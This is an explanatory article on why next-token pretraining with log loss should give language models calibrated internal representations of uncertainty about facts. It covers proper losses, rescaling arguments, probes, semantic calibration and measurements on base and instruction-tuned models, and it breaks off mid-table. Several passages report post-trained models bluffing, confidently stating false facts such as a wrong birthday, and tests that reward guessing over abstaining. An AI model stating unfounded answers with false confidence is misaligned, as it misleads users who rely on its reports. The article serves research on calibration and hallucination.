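# Why next-token pretraining should give language models internal representations of uncertainty about facts

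## What the claim is and the concepts it rests on

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word piece that might come next. Developers first train the model on very large collections of text, penalising it whenever it gives a low probability to the word that did come next. Several researchers argue that to keep this penalty low, a model has to treat facts it has learned differently from facts it has not, so its internal numbers should represent how uncertain it is, even when all its sentences sound equally sure.

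Countless documents give Albert Einstein's date of birth, 14 March 1879. A language model that predicts well should therefore continue "Albert Einstein was born on" with nearly all its probability on that date, divided between the British and American orders of day and month. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses an obscure name, the first author's own, in "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". If his birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a good predictor can still be confident that a date follows and that it will not be 31 June, but it should give each day of the year a probability of roughly 1/365. Many people fall between these two cases, with birthdays that occur once in the data, for instance in an obituary, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

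A model that spreads its probability correctly over possible birthdays still has to continue the sentence, and any date it outputs will almost certainly be wrong. The claim is therefore about what a model computes, and it could be true of a model that regularly outputs false birthdays.

### Training on the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. One model that Kalai and colleagues discuss splits "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. To write text, the program draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. The probability of a whole continuation $z$ after a prompt $x$ is then the product of the single steps:

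$$p(z \mid x) = p(z_1 \mid x)\, p(z_2 \mid x, z_1)\, p(z_3 \mid x, z_1, z_2) \cdots$$

In next-token pretraining, the first stage of training, the model makes these predictions on text that already exists, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters little by little to reduce the log loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose for simplicity that a date is a single token. A model that gave Einstein's birthday a probability of 0.95 incurs a loss of 0.05 (with natural logarithms), while one that gave Kalai's birthday 1/365 incurs a loss of 5.9. Over all the text, training tries to minimise the average

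$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution that the training text comes from and $\hat{p}$ is the model's approximation of it. Another name for this quantity is cross-entropy.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's post accompanying the 2025 paper, points out that sentences are not labeled true or false during pretraining. The model learns only from what people wrote, so its probabilities are predictions about text and track the truth only as far as the text does. If most documents repeat a misconception, the model must assign it a high probability to achieve a low loss.

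A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It produces text that resembles its training documents, so it might follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with another quiz question. Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, turns the base model into an assistant that answers "Paris". Developers give the model example answers to imitate, or they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high scores from human raters or automatic graders.

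### Calibration, and a forecaster who learns nothing

The standard test for probabilities comes from weather forecasting. A. P. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considers a forecaster who announces a probability of rain every day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days for which he announced 30 percent, and the same agreement holds for every other probability he uses. On a graph of observed frequency against announced probability, the points then lie along the diagonal.

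Dawid points out that this test needs no "true" probability of rain for any given day, which makes it suitable for facts. Kalai's birthday is already settled, so a probability of 1/365 describes how little the predictor knows about it. One can check that probability only by looking at many such predictions together.

Calibration is also a weak requirement. As Dawid notes, a forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow. *Calibeating*, a paper on the theory of forecasting, gives a simpler example in which it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster announces 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even days, while another announces 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but they differ on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower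 is better, and the first forecaster gets 0 while the second gets 0.25.

The 50-percent forecaster lacks refinement, the ability to separate the cases it can predict from those it can't. Similarly, a model that gave every date a probability of 1/365 for every person, including Einstein, would be very well calibrated, but its probabilities wouldn't show which birthdays it had learned. To have useful uncertainty about facts, a model needs refinement as well as calibration, with a sharp distribution for Einstein's birthday and a flat one for Kalai's.

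### Ignorance and open wording

A flat distribution does not always mean that the model lacks a fact. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares two sentences. In one, a model gives "Finland" a probability of 5 percent and then writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland. The lake is in Sweden, and the low probability was a sign of the error. In the other, the model gives "lakes" a probability of 5 percent and then writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes". Here the low probability is not a sign of error, because the remaining 95 percent may be spread over "landscapes", "cities" and other words that would have been equally suitable.

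The doubt about Finland is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge that more data could supply. The doubt about "lakes" is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variety in what a writer may put next. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the kind that no further training could remove. Many tokens involve both. After "Albert Einstein was born on", a model may be certain of the date and still unsure whether the day or the month comes first.

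That paper also gives the usual way to write the division as a formula:

$$H(y \mid x) = H(y \mid x, \theta) + I(y; \theta).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. We can treat each setting of $\theta$ as one complete hypothesis about where text comes from. Under every reasonable hypothesis, "Sweden has beautiful" leaves several words open, and the first term on the right, the aleatoric part, measures that spread. With Vänern, each hypothesis puts all the probability on one country, but the country differs between hypotheses. The second term, the epistemic part, measures that difference. A trained model outputs a single distribution for the next token, something like an average over the hypotheses, so its output gives only the total on the left. Nobody can recover the two parts from one token's probability, which is a reason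 to look further inside the model.

### Looking inside with probes

Between the input text and the output probabilities lie many layers of computation. At every layer and every token position the model computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, and a final step converts the vector from the last layer into probabilities for the next token. A researcher who wants to find out whether hidden states carry some property trains a probe on them. The researcher might run a model on several thousand trivia questions, save the hidden state at the last token of each question, note whether the model then answered correctly, and fit a small classifier to predict right or wrong from the saved vector. In the simplest version, a linear probe, the prediction is

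$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are the weights that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The test is how well the probe does on questions that played no part in fitting it. Researchers keep probes small on purpose, since a large classifier might work out the property for itself instead of finding it in the vector.

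### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People use "the model's confidence" to mean at least four different things, and much of the disagreement about what models know comes from switching between these meanings.

The probability of a token depends on the exact words before it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose it starts with "Paris" 40 percent of the time, "It's" 35 percent and "The" 25 percent. Each first token then has a probability below one half, even though all three answers mean the same thing.

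The probability that an answer is right depends on what the whole answer means and whether that is true. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate it by sampling many answers to one question, grouping those that share a meaning and taking the share of the largest group. In the French example this share would be 100 percent. The share is a good estimate only if the model is also calibrated at the level of meaning, so that groups with a 70 percent share are correct 70 percent of the time. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) includes another method, which appends the word "True" to the model's answer and measures the probability the model gives to that word.

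A readable signal in the hidden states is whatever a probe can extract from them. It may agree with the token probabilities, or it may separate kinds of uncertainty that they combine, such as uncertainty about a fact and about how to word it. Users see the signal only if someone builds a probe and displays the result.

Users see the model's stated confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) distinguishes three forms of it: words such as "might", abstention ("I don't know"), and a numerical score, for instance from 1 to 5. All three consist of ordinary tokens. A model writes "61%" because it is a likely continuation, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees that the figure comes from an internal estimate. Pretraining doesn't particularly encourage such a link. Biographers generally know when their subject was born and write the date without hedging, so a model that imitates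 biographies will learn the unhedged phrasing whether or not it has learned the date.

An example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows how much these quantities can differ. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available post-trained model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Each reply on its own expressed full confidence. The differences between them suggest that the model's underlying distribution over dates is spread out, though three samples are too few to show its shape.

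### The argument in four steps

With these distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows. Its parts come from different groups of researchers.

1. Log loss rewards accurate probabilities. A model that systematically puts too much or too little probability on some kind of continuation could lower its loss by correcting the error, so training should push its probabilities towards calibration. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, put it simply in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast: because the model has to put a probability on everything, "it ends up being very calibrated".

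2. Accuracy about whole answers requires the model to anticipate its own confidence. The model writes one token at a time, and its first token already affects which answers remain likely. To give "Paris"-type answers the right total probability, Nakkiran and colleagues argue, it must in some implicit sense "know" how likely it is to end up with one before it has settled on the wording.

3. That information sits in the hidden states in readable form. The model computes its probabilities from its hidden states, so anything that shapes the probabilities must pass through them. The further claim is that a small probe can read it there. Ahdritz and colleagues go as far as to suggest that models may "natively encode" epistemic uncertainty, while admitting that they do not know why this would be so.

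4. Post-training changes what the model says more than what it computes. On this view an assistant that bluffs still carries the uncertainty it acquired in pretraining and has learned to talk over it, in part because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". The Decoder reported an early version of the idea from a 2023 talk by Schulman. He said that models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question, and that training them on answers to questions they cannot answer teaches them to make things up.

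Each link can fail separately. Training might leave a model calibrated on average, like the 50-percent forecaster, but barely able to distinguish facts it knows from facts it doesn't. A model might predict every token well and still have no estimate, when it starts an answer, of how the answer will turn out. The hidden states might contain such an estimate in a form that a simple probe can't read, or a probe might succeed by detecting something else, such as how famous the person in the question is. Post-training might change the model's internal computation as well as how it talks. A failure early in the chain doesn't settle the later questions, because a probe could find a clear signal of uncertainty in a model's hidden states even if the explanation from log loss were wrong about how it got there.

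## Why log loss rewards accurate probabilities

The argument starts from a property of the penalty itself. Suppose that after a certain kind of sentence writers continue with "yes" 70 percent of the time and with "no" 30 percent of the time, and that a model gives "yes" the probability $r$. Its average log loss on such sentences is

$$-0.7 \ln r - 0.3 \ln(1-r).$$

When the true probability of "yes" is 0.7, a model that assigns it $r = 0.7$ has an average loss of 0.611 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). An overconfident model with $r = 0.9$ has an average loss of 0.765, because its loss on each "no" is 2.30 instead of 1.20. An underconfident model with $r = 0.5$ has an average loss of 0.693. For any true probability $q$, the slope of the average loss with respect to $r$ is $(r-q)/(r(1-r))$. The slope is negative when $r$ is below $q$ and positive when $r$ is above it, so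 the average loss has a single minimum at $r = q$.

Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. The squared error behind the Brier score is also proper, but some penalties that look reasonable are not. If the penalty were one minus the probability given to the actual outcome, the average in the example would be $0.7 - 0.4r$, which is lowest at $r = 1$. Training on that penalty would push a model toward giving probability 1 to whichever outcome it considered most likely.

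Log loss stays proper when there are thousands of possible next tokens. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the average loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_c\, H(p_c) + \mathbb{E}_c\, \mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, \hat p_c).$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $p_c$ is the true distribution of the next token and $\hat p_c$ is the model's distribution. The first part is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(p_c/\hat p_c)$ over next tokens drawn from $p_c$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

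For an unknown birthday, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all dates has an average loss of 5.90 nats. Putting half the probability on one arbitrary date and spreading the rest evenly over the others raises the average loss to 6.57 nats.

### The rescaling argument

No real model reaches the minimum loss over all possible distributions. Training ends when further small changes to the model barely reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that even this kind of local minimum implies a limited form of calibration.

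Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold, and call this set $T$. Let $a = \hat p(T)$ be the share of the model's own output that falls in $T$, and let $b = p(T)$ be the share of the training distribution that does. The miscalibration $\delta$ is the gap between them, $|a - b|$. Now multiply the probability of every text in $T$ by a factor $s$, leave the others alone, and divide everything by $sa + 1 - a$ so that the total is one again. A fraction $b$ of real texts gain a factor $s$, and all texts share the division, so the loss becomes

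$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s) = \mathcal{L}(\hat p) - b \ln s + \ln(sa + 1 - a).$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is $-b/s + a/(sa + 1 - a)$. At $s = 1$, before any rescaling, the slope is $a - b$, which has absolute value $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small rescaling in the right direction lowers the loss, so the model was not at a local minimum.

Suppose 60 percent of a model's output falls in $T$ but only 50 percent of real text does. The slope is then 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities in $T$ by two thirds and renormalizing brings the model's share down to 50 percent and saves 0.02 nats per text. As Kalai and colleagues state, the argument requires the model to be flexible enough that some change in its parameters at least approximates this rescaling.

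An auditor could estimate $\delta$ without knowing which texts are true, by comparing the share of training texts whose probability under the model exceeds the threshold with the share of the model's own samples that do. Kalai and colleagues call a small $\delta$ a "weak form" of calibration, but it is enough for their lower bound on the rate of hallucination. The condition involves only one threshold, which they set at one divided by the number of plausible false texts. A uniform distribution over all plausible texts, true and false, always meets this condition, because it gives each text a probability below the threshold, so $T$ is empty and both shares are zero.

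### When no simple correction helps

Rescaling is only one way to adjust a model's probabilities. For yes/no outcomes, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, consider every adjustment that replaces each probability $v$ with a number $\kappa(v)$ that depends only on $v$. If the loss is proper and has only one minimum, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its expected loss.

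A predictor can lower its log loss whenever its probabilities don't match how often the events happen. If events given a 70 percent chance happen 60 percent of the time, replacing every 70 with 60 lowers the loss on those cases and leaves the others unchanged. If they happen 70 percent of the time, 70 is already the best single number for that group, because log loss is proper. The same reasoning applies to every other probability the predictor uses.

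A neural network can't easily make an adjustment that turns 70 percent into 60 and leaves 69.9 percent alone. The main theorem therefore allows only smooth corrections, whose size changes no faster than the prediction itself. For log loss these corrections act on the log-odds, $\ln(v/(1-v))$, which a network computes just before it converts its result into a probability. Błasiok and colleagues call the largest saving from such corrections the post-processing gap. They relate it to a smooth calibration error $\varepsilon$, which is the strongest link between the prediction errors and any smooth function of the log-odds:

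$$2\varepsilon^2 \le \text{gap} \le 4\varepsilon.$$

If smooth corrections can save at most 0.0002 nats, the calibration error is at most 0.01. This bound grows with the square root of the possible saving, so even a saving of 0.02 nats is compatible with an error as large as 0.1.

Minimising a proper loss does not always produce calibrated probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits a single S-shaped curve. Half the cases are "no", with measurements spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with measurements spread evenly between −1 and 3. The correct probability of "yes" is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. An S-curve can't match these two jumps, and the best-fitting curve is badly miscalibrated. Logistic regression could also have predicted a constant 50 percent, which is perfectly calibrated, but the best-fitting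 curve has a lower loss because it separates the cases below −1 from those above 1.

Deep networks can more easily correct their own predictions, since an extra layer or two can carry out a smooth adjustment. If such an adjustment would noticeably improve a state-of-the-art model, its developers or the training algorithm would probably have found it already. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this idea for squared error, assuming that training minimises the loss plus $\lambda$ times a measure of complexity and that a smooth correction adds at most one unit of complexity. A smooth correction can then reduce the loss by at most $\lambda$, so the calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Whether ordinary training behaves this way is unproven, and they describe their conjecture about the training algorithm as "informal and speculative".

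These results also concern the loss on the whole distribution of cases, but training uses only a sample. A network that memorises a small training set can achieve a very low training loss by giving every answer in that set a probability near one, but it will then be overconfident on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues think this is why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Many language models read their training text only once, so most passages are new to the model when it predicts them, and the training loss stays close to the loss on fresh text. This helps with patterns that recur across millions of documents, but a birthday that occurs in one obituary is still a single observation, however large the collection.

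### Calibration without knowledge

The 50-percent forecaster passes all these tests, but its lack of refinement increases its log loss. Suppose a model answers many yes/no questions. Its preferred answer is right 90 percent of the time on half of them and 50 percent of the time on the other half, so it is right 70 percent of the time overall.

If the model assigns 70 percent to its preferred answer on every question, it is perfectly calibrated and its loss is 0.611 nats per question. If it assigns 90 percent on the first kind and 50 percent on the second, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its loss falls to 0.509, the average of 0.325 and 0.693. This reduction of 0.102 nats comes from refinement. Adjusting the 70 percent outputs could not achieve it, because they are all the same number. The model has to use something in the question that separates the two kinds.

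A third model also separates them but is overconfident, giving 99 percent where 90 would be correct. The table splits each model's loss above the minimum of 0.509 into the parts due to miscalibration and missing refinement.

| Probability given to the preferred answer | Loss per question | Due to miscalibration | Due to missing refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 0.611 | 0 | 0.102 |
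| 90% on one kind, 50% on the other | 0.509 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% on one kind, 50% on the other | 0.581 | 0.072 | 0 |

The overconfident model has a lower loss than the calibrated model that always gives 70 percent, so log loss doesn't reward calibration above everything else. As with the S-curve, training can favour a miscalibrated model if that model extracts more information from its input and training can't find a better one.

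The same division applies to next-token prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a model that, like the 50-percent forecaster, ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency. In their analysis, a calibrated model's avoidable loss measures the information in the context that its predictions fail to use. This gives a more specific reason than calibration does to expect internal representations of uncertainty. A model that can detect from a name whether it has stored that person's birthday has a lower loss than one that treats all names alike.

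The size of the reward depends on how often such cases come up. If questions like those in the example account for one token in a thousand, separating them lowers the average loss over the training text by about 0.0001 nats per token. Training then favours the distinction only slightly, and a small model may lower its loss more by using its limited capacity for grammar or common phrases.

### Calibration of base models

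Early measurements of calibration gave mixed results. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) tested T5 and other language models on question answering. T5 was accurate, but the probabilities it gave to candidate answers were a poor match for how often those answers were right. Phrasing each answer in several ways and giving the models retrieved evidence improved calibration, which suggests that the wording caused part of the problem.

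Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, removed most of the wording problem by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that the model only had to predict a token such as "(B)". They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, which had only been pretrained, except in a short side study. On BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Calibration was also good on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

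Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks, so models could be well calibrated on subjects they knew little about. But changing the format by replacing one answer option with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration. Log loss rewards accurate probabilities on text like the training text, which presumably includes enough quizzes with lettered options for the benefit to carry over to them. The proofs don't show how far the benefit extends to less familiar formats.

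OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contains a similar test before and after reinforcement learning, and Kalai and colleagues reprint the two histograms. The questions again had only the answers A, B, C and D. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning, which no longer trains on log loss alone. Kadavath and colleagues had seen something similar in models trained with human feedback, but found that one temperature setting, which flattens or sharpens all the probabilities together, made those models fairly well calibrated on several tests. Since such a simple post-processing correction worked, much of the loss of calibration in those models was a uniform distortion rather than a loss of the ability to tell likely right answers from likely wrong ones.

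Both multiple-choice studies are several years old, and their questions differ from ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested next-token prediction directly on 45 publicly available base models, from 7 million to 72 billion parameters. They used 96 passages from an August 2026 web crawl to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. For each model, they used part of the text to fit corrections based only on its predictions, then measured how much these corrections lowered the loss on the rest. This reduction is close to a practical estimate of the post-processing gap.

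The simplest correction, which adjusted only the probability of the most likely token, never lowered the loss by as much as 0.05 percent, and it slightly raised the loss for one model. More flexible corrections, which could change the whole distribution, lowered the loss by less than 0.34 percent. For the 23 models in the Pythia and Qwen families, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also sorted predictions by the probability of the top token and compared that probability with how often the token came next. The average gap was between 0.44 and 1.64 percentage points. In the Qwen2.5 series, the gap was about 0.76 points smaller for the 72-billion-parameter model than for the smallest, but it did not clearly change between 14 and 72 billion parameters.

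The researchers also trained small models that predict one byte at a time. With only 256 possible outcomes, they could fit a flexible correction more easily and estimate how much of the loss was avoidable. In all 24 settings, correcting the predictions recovered less than 1 percent of the avoidable loss. Nearly all the avoidable loss that they could identify therefore came from information the models had failed to use, rather than from distorted probabilities.

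The reduction in loss from a correction gives only a minimum for the calibration error, because a better correction might reduce the loss further. Averaging over all tokens can also hide errors about rare facts. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on an obscure fact, and a model assigns 50 percent to its top candidate where 10 percent would be right. The error adds an average of 0.37 nats to the loss on each such token, but for a model with a typical loss of 2 nats per token, it raises the total by less than 0.02 percent. A correction based only on the probability the model assigned could do little about this error, because 50 percent would be accurate almost everywhere else in the text. These tests therefore support the claim that base models are calibrated on ordinary text, but they leave open whether the same holds for facts such as the birthdays of little-known people.

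### Errors over long generations

All these tests show the model text that people wrote. When a model writes, it reads its own output, and any mistake becomes part of the context for the next token. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study what happens then. They call a model entropy calibrated if its average uncertainty over its own text equals its average loss on human text:

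$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}[-\log \hat p(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log \hat p(y)].$$

If the left side is larger, the model's text is less predictable than human text and tends to become incoherent. If the left side is smaller, the text tends to become repetitive.

Cao and colleagues gave base models from four families the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution and let them continue up to 1,024 tokens. The loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over human text, but the uncertainty per token kept rising over the models' own text. Theory predicts this pattern. If a model's distribution is close to the true one, its uncertainty starts near its loss, but the difference between them at step $t$ can grow with the square root of $t$. An answer of a few tokens, such as a date, is therefore much less prone to this problem than a long biography.

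Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted the calibration error to a power of model size and found an exponent of about −0.05 on average for articles and stories, and about −0.3 for code. The error fell somewhat faster with size in newer model families, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. Cao and colleagues calculate that with an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

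Cao and colleagues explain this by rare words. In their simplified model, the $i$-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and a generation goes off course whenever it includes a token that occurred only once in training. With $m$ training tokens, the chance of this at each step is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. For prose, the measured $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more training data barely lowers the chance, because it keeps bringing in new rare words. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3, near the observed value. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only three datasets, and Cao and colleagues ask for tests on more. The study also measures predictability, not truth, so it doesn't show how fast factual errors build up.

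Developers usually keep long texts coherent by preventing the model from choosing unlikely tokens. This reduces the model's uncertainty but raises its log loss on human text, since people sometimes choose unlikely words. Training models to follow instructions also raises this loss, and in the largest models it reduces uncertainty too much. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle avoid the trade-off. Their procedure adjusts each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it is likely to be. It takes too much computation to use, and it depends on a predictor that can estimate this future uncertainty from the text so far.

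## How a model can know its confidence before it writes an answer

A model that is calibrated on average over all tokens may still be overconfident about its answers, because the average can hide errors about facts. A model can also phrase the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability measures its confidence in the meaning.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that log loss should still make base models calibrated over whole answers, if a model can tell from the question how likely it is to give each answer. This is the most direct argument that the training loss leads to an internal estimate of confidence.

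### Grouping answers by meaning

The argument uses a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question $x$ and a complete response $z$ and returns one of $K$ classes. For factual questions, $B$ puts all responses that name Paris in one class and all that name Rome in another. The probability of a class is the total probability of the strings in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\, B(x,z) = k} p(z \mid x).$$

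The class with the highest probability, $k^*$, counts as the model's answer, and its probability $\pi_x(k^*)$ is the semantic confidence. If $y$ is the reference answer, the model is $B$-calibrated when

$$\Pr\left[B(x,y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = v\right] = v$$

for every confidence $v$. Of the questions with 70 percent semantic confidence, the model's top answer is then right on 70 percent. Semantic calibration is the special case in which $B$ groups by meaning. A model may be calibrated under one grouping and not under another, and the definition covers only the top class. Full calibration, for all the classes together, is too strong to expect when there are many of them.

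Semantic entropy is a closely related measure, which Farquhar and colleagues popularised in *Nature* in 2024. It takes all the classes into account:

$$H(\pi_x) = -\sum_k \pi_x(k) \ln \pi_x(k).$$

Class probabilities of 70 and 30 percent give an entropy of 0.61 nats, while 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent give 0.94. The semantic confidence is 70 percent in both cases. To estimate semantic confidence, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) draws ten responses per question and uses a second language model to group two responses together if each implies the other.

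A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero and a semantic confidence of 100 percent, so neither measure detects the error. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes this problem for the spread of sampled answers. Calibration can't rule out such errors on a particular question, but it limits how common they are, because a calibrated model's answers with 95 percent confidence are wrong only 5 percent of the time.

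### A saving that training should find

Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that is right on only 60 percent of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70 percent. The model could lower its loss by making its most likely answer less likely on all of those questions. Multiplying the probability of every string that expresses that answer by 0.643, then dividing all probabilities by 0.75 so that they add up to one, lowers the answer's total probability to 60 percent. The relative probabilities of different wordings of the same answer do not change, and the average loss falls by 0.023 nats per answer.

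The general correction multiplies the top class by $e^{t}$, where $t$ can depend on the confidence $v$ but on nothing else. If $a$ is the model's accuracy at confidence $v$, the part of the loss that changes is

$$-at + \ln(ve^{t} + 1 - v).$$

The slope of the loss curve at $t = 0$ is $v - a$, so whenever confidence and accuracy differ, a correction can lower the loss, as in the rescaling argument of Kalai and colleagues. When they are equal, the slope is zero, and no correction helps because the curve is convex.

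By Theorem 7 of the paper, a model is perfectly $B$-calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no correction of this form lowers its loss on those questions. This holds for every model and every grouping. A quantitative version has the same form as the bound of Błasiok and colleagues for yes/no outcomes. It implies that a model must be close to calibrated if such corrections can lower its loss only slightly.

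### Correcting an answer one token at a time

A language model can directly change only the probabilities of single tokens, starting with the first, and not the probability of a whole class of answers. Suppose one of the questions with 70 percent confidence asks for the capital of Australia, and the model's most likely answer is Sydney. The model begins half of its responses with "It's" and half with "The". It names Sydney 90 percent of the time after "It's" and 50 percent of the time after "The", which averages to 70 percent.

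To reduce Sydney to 60 percent overall without disturbing anything else, the model has to begin with "It's" 45 percent of the time and "The" 55 percent, even though neither word names a city. The size of the change depends on how often each opening leads to Sydney. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the general rule:

$$p'(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \left[1 + (e^{t} - 1)\, g_i\right].$$

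Here $z_{<i}$ is the response so far, and $g_i$ is the probability that the finished response will be in the model's top class if the model writes the candidate token $z_i$ next. The value before the first token, $g_0$, is the semantic confidence, which determines $t$. In the example, $g_1$ is 0.9 for "It's" and 0.5 for "The".

In the paper's informal statement that a model must "know" its confidence in advance, "know" means that a small computation on top of the network can produce these values. Theorem 10 shows that computing the corrected token probabilities from these values takes little extra computation, using an arithmetic circuit of constant depth whose width grows in proportion to the number of classes.

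The rule also shows when a model needs less foresight. If both openings led to Sydney 70 percent of the time, their factors would be equal and the first token would need no change. The model could make the whole correction at the token that names the city, where 70 percent is the probability of the token "Sydney". A model most needs an early estimate when the first words already favour one answer, or when the answer emerges gradually over many tokens.

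### Which steps have proofs

The complete argument has several links, and Nakkiran and colleagues are explicit that only one of them has a full proof.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated over answers exactly when no correction of its top class lowers the loss | Proved (Theorem 7) |
| If a model knows its chances of reaching its top answer, the correction is easy to learn | Weaker result proved: the correction is easy to represent (Theorem 10) |
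| Pretraining leaves no easily learned correction unused | Informal assumption, with a proof for a simplified setting |
| This also holds on each set of test questions | Assumption |
| Predicting the answer distribution from the question alone is a good enough test | Heuristic, checked by experiment |

In the second row, the difference between representing and learning matters because a network may be able to represent a computation that training never finds, if the loss doesn't improve gradually along the way to it. For the third row, Nakkiran and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and other researchers. It shows, roughly, that minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks produces a model that no correction expressible by a small network can improve. Real training doesn't find the exact minimum, so the theorem makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

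Theorem 7 applies to one distribution at a time, but developers train a model on a huge mixture of text and researchers then test it on trivia or school mathematics. A model could be calibrated on the mixture as a whole because its overconfidence on trivia cancels its underconfidence on arithmetic. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can correct its confidence separately for different kinds of question if it can easily tell them apart, which is likely for datasets as distinct as theirs. By the same reasoning, a model should be calibrated separately on questions about famous and obscure people only if it can distinguish the two and if such questions are common enough in the training text for the correction to be worth learning.

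They also exclude questions unlike the training distribution, such as those in TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. They would not be surprised to find miscalibration on these questions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the answer options were lettered. The theory allows either outcome, so results on TruthfulQA aren't evidence for or against it.

### Calibration of whole answers

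To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets with open-ended answers: GSM8K (school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen for their difficulty). Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a complete sentence, or chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. They tested chain-of-thought only on the two mathematics datasets.

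For each question, they sampled 50 responses and grouped them by final answer. Simple text matching was usually enough to compare numbers, and another language model extracted and compared the other answers. They then measured the gap between semantic confidence and accuracy as a smoothed average from 0 to 1.

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. The worked examples in the sentence prompts were deliberately worded in different ways, so this result supports the idea that calibration holds for meanings as well as for particular strings. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, but that trend doesn't seem to hold for this measure.

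Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated in all three styles, usually through overconfidence. The errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how large the differences can be:

| Model and response style | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Base, sentence | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Base, chain-of-thought | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
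| Instruction-tuned, short answer | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
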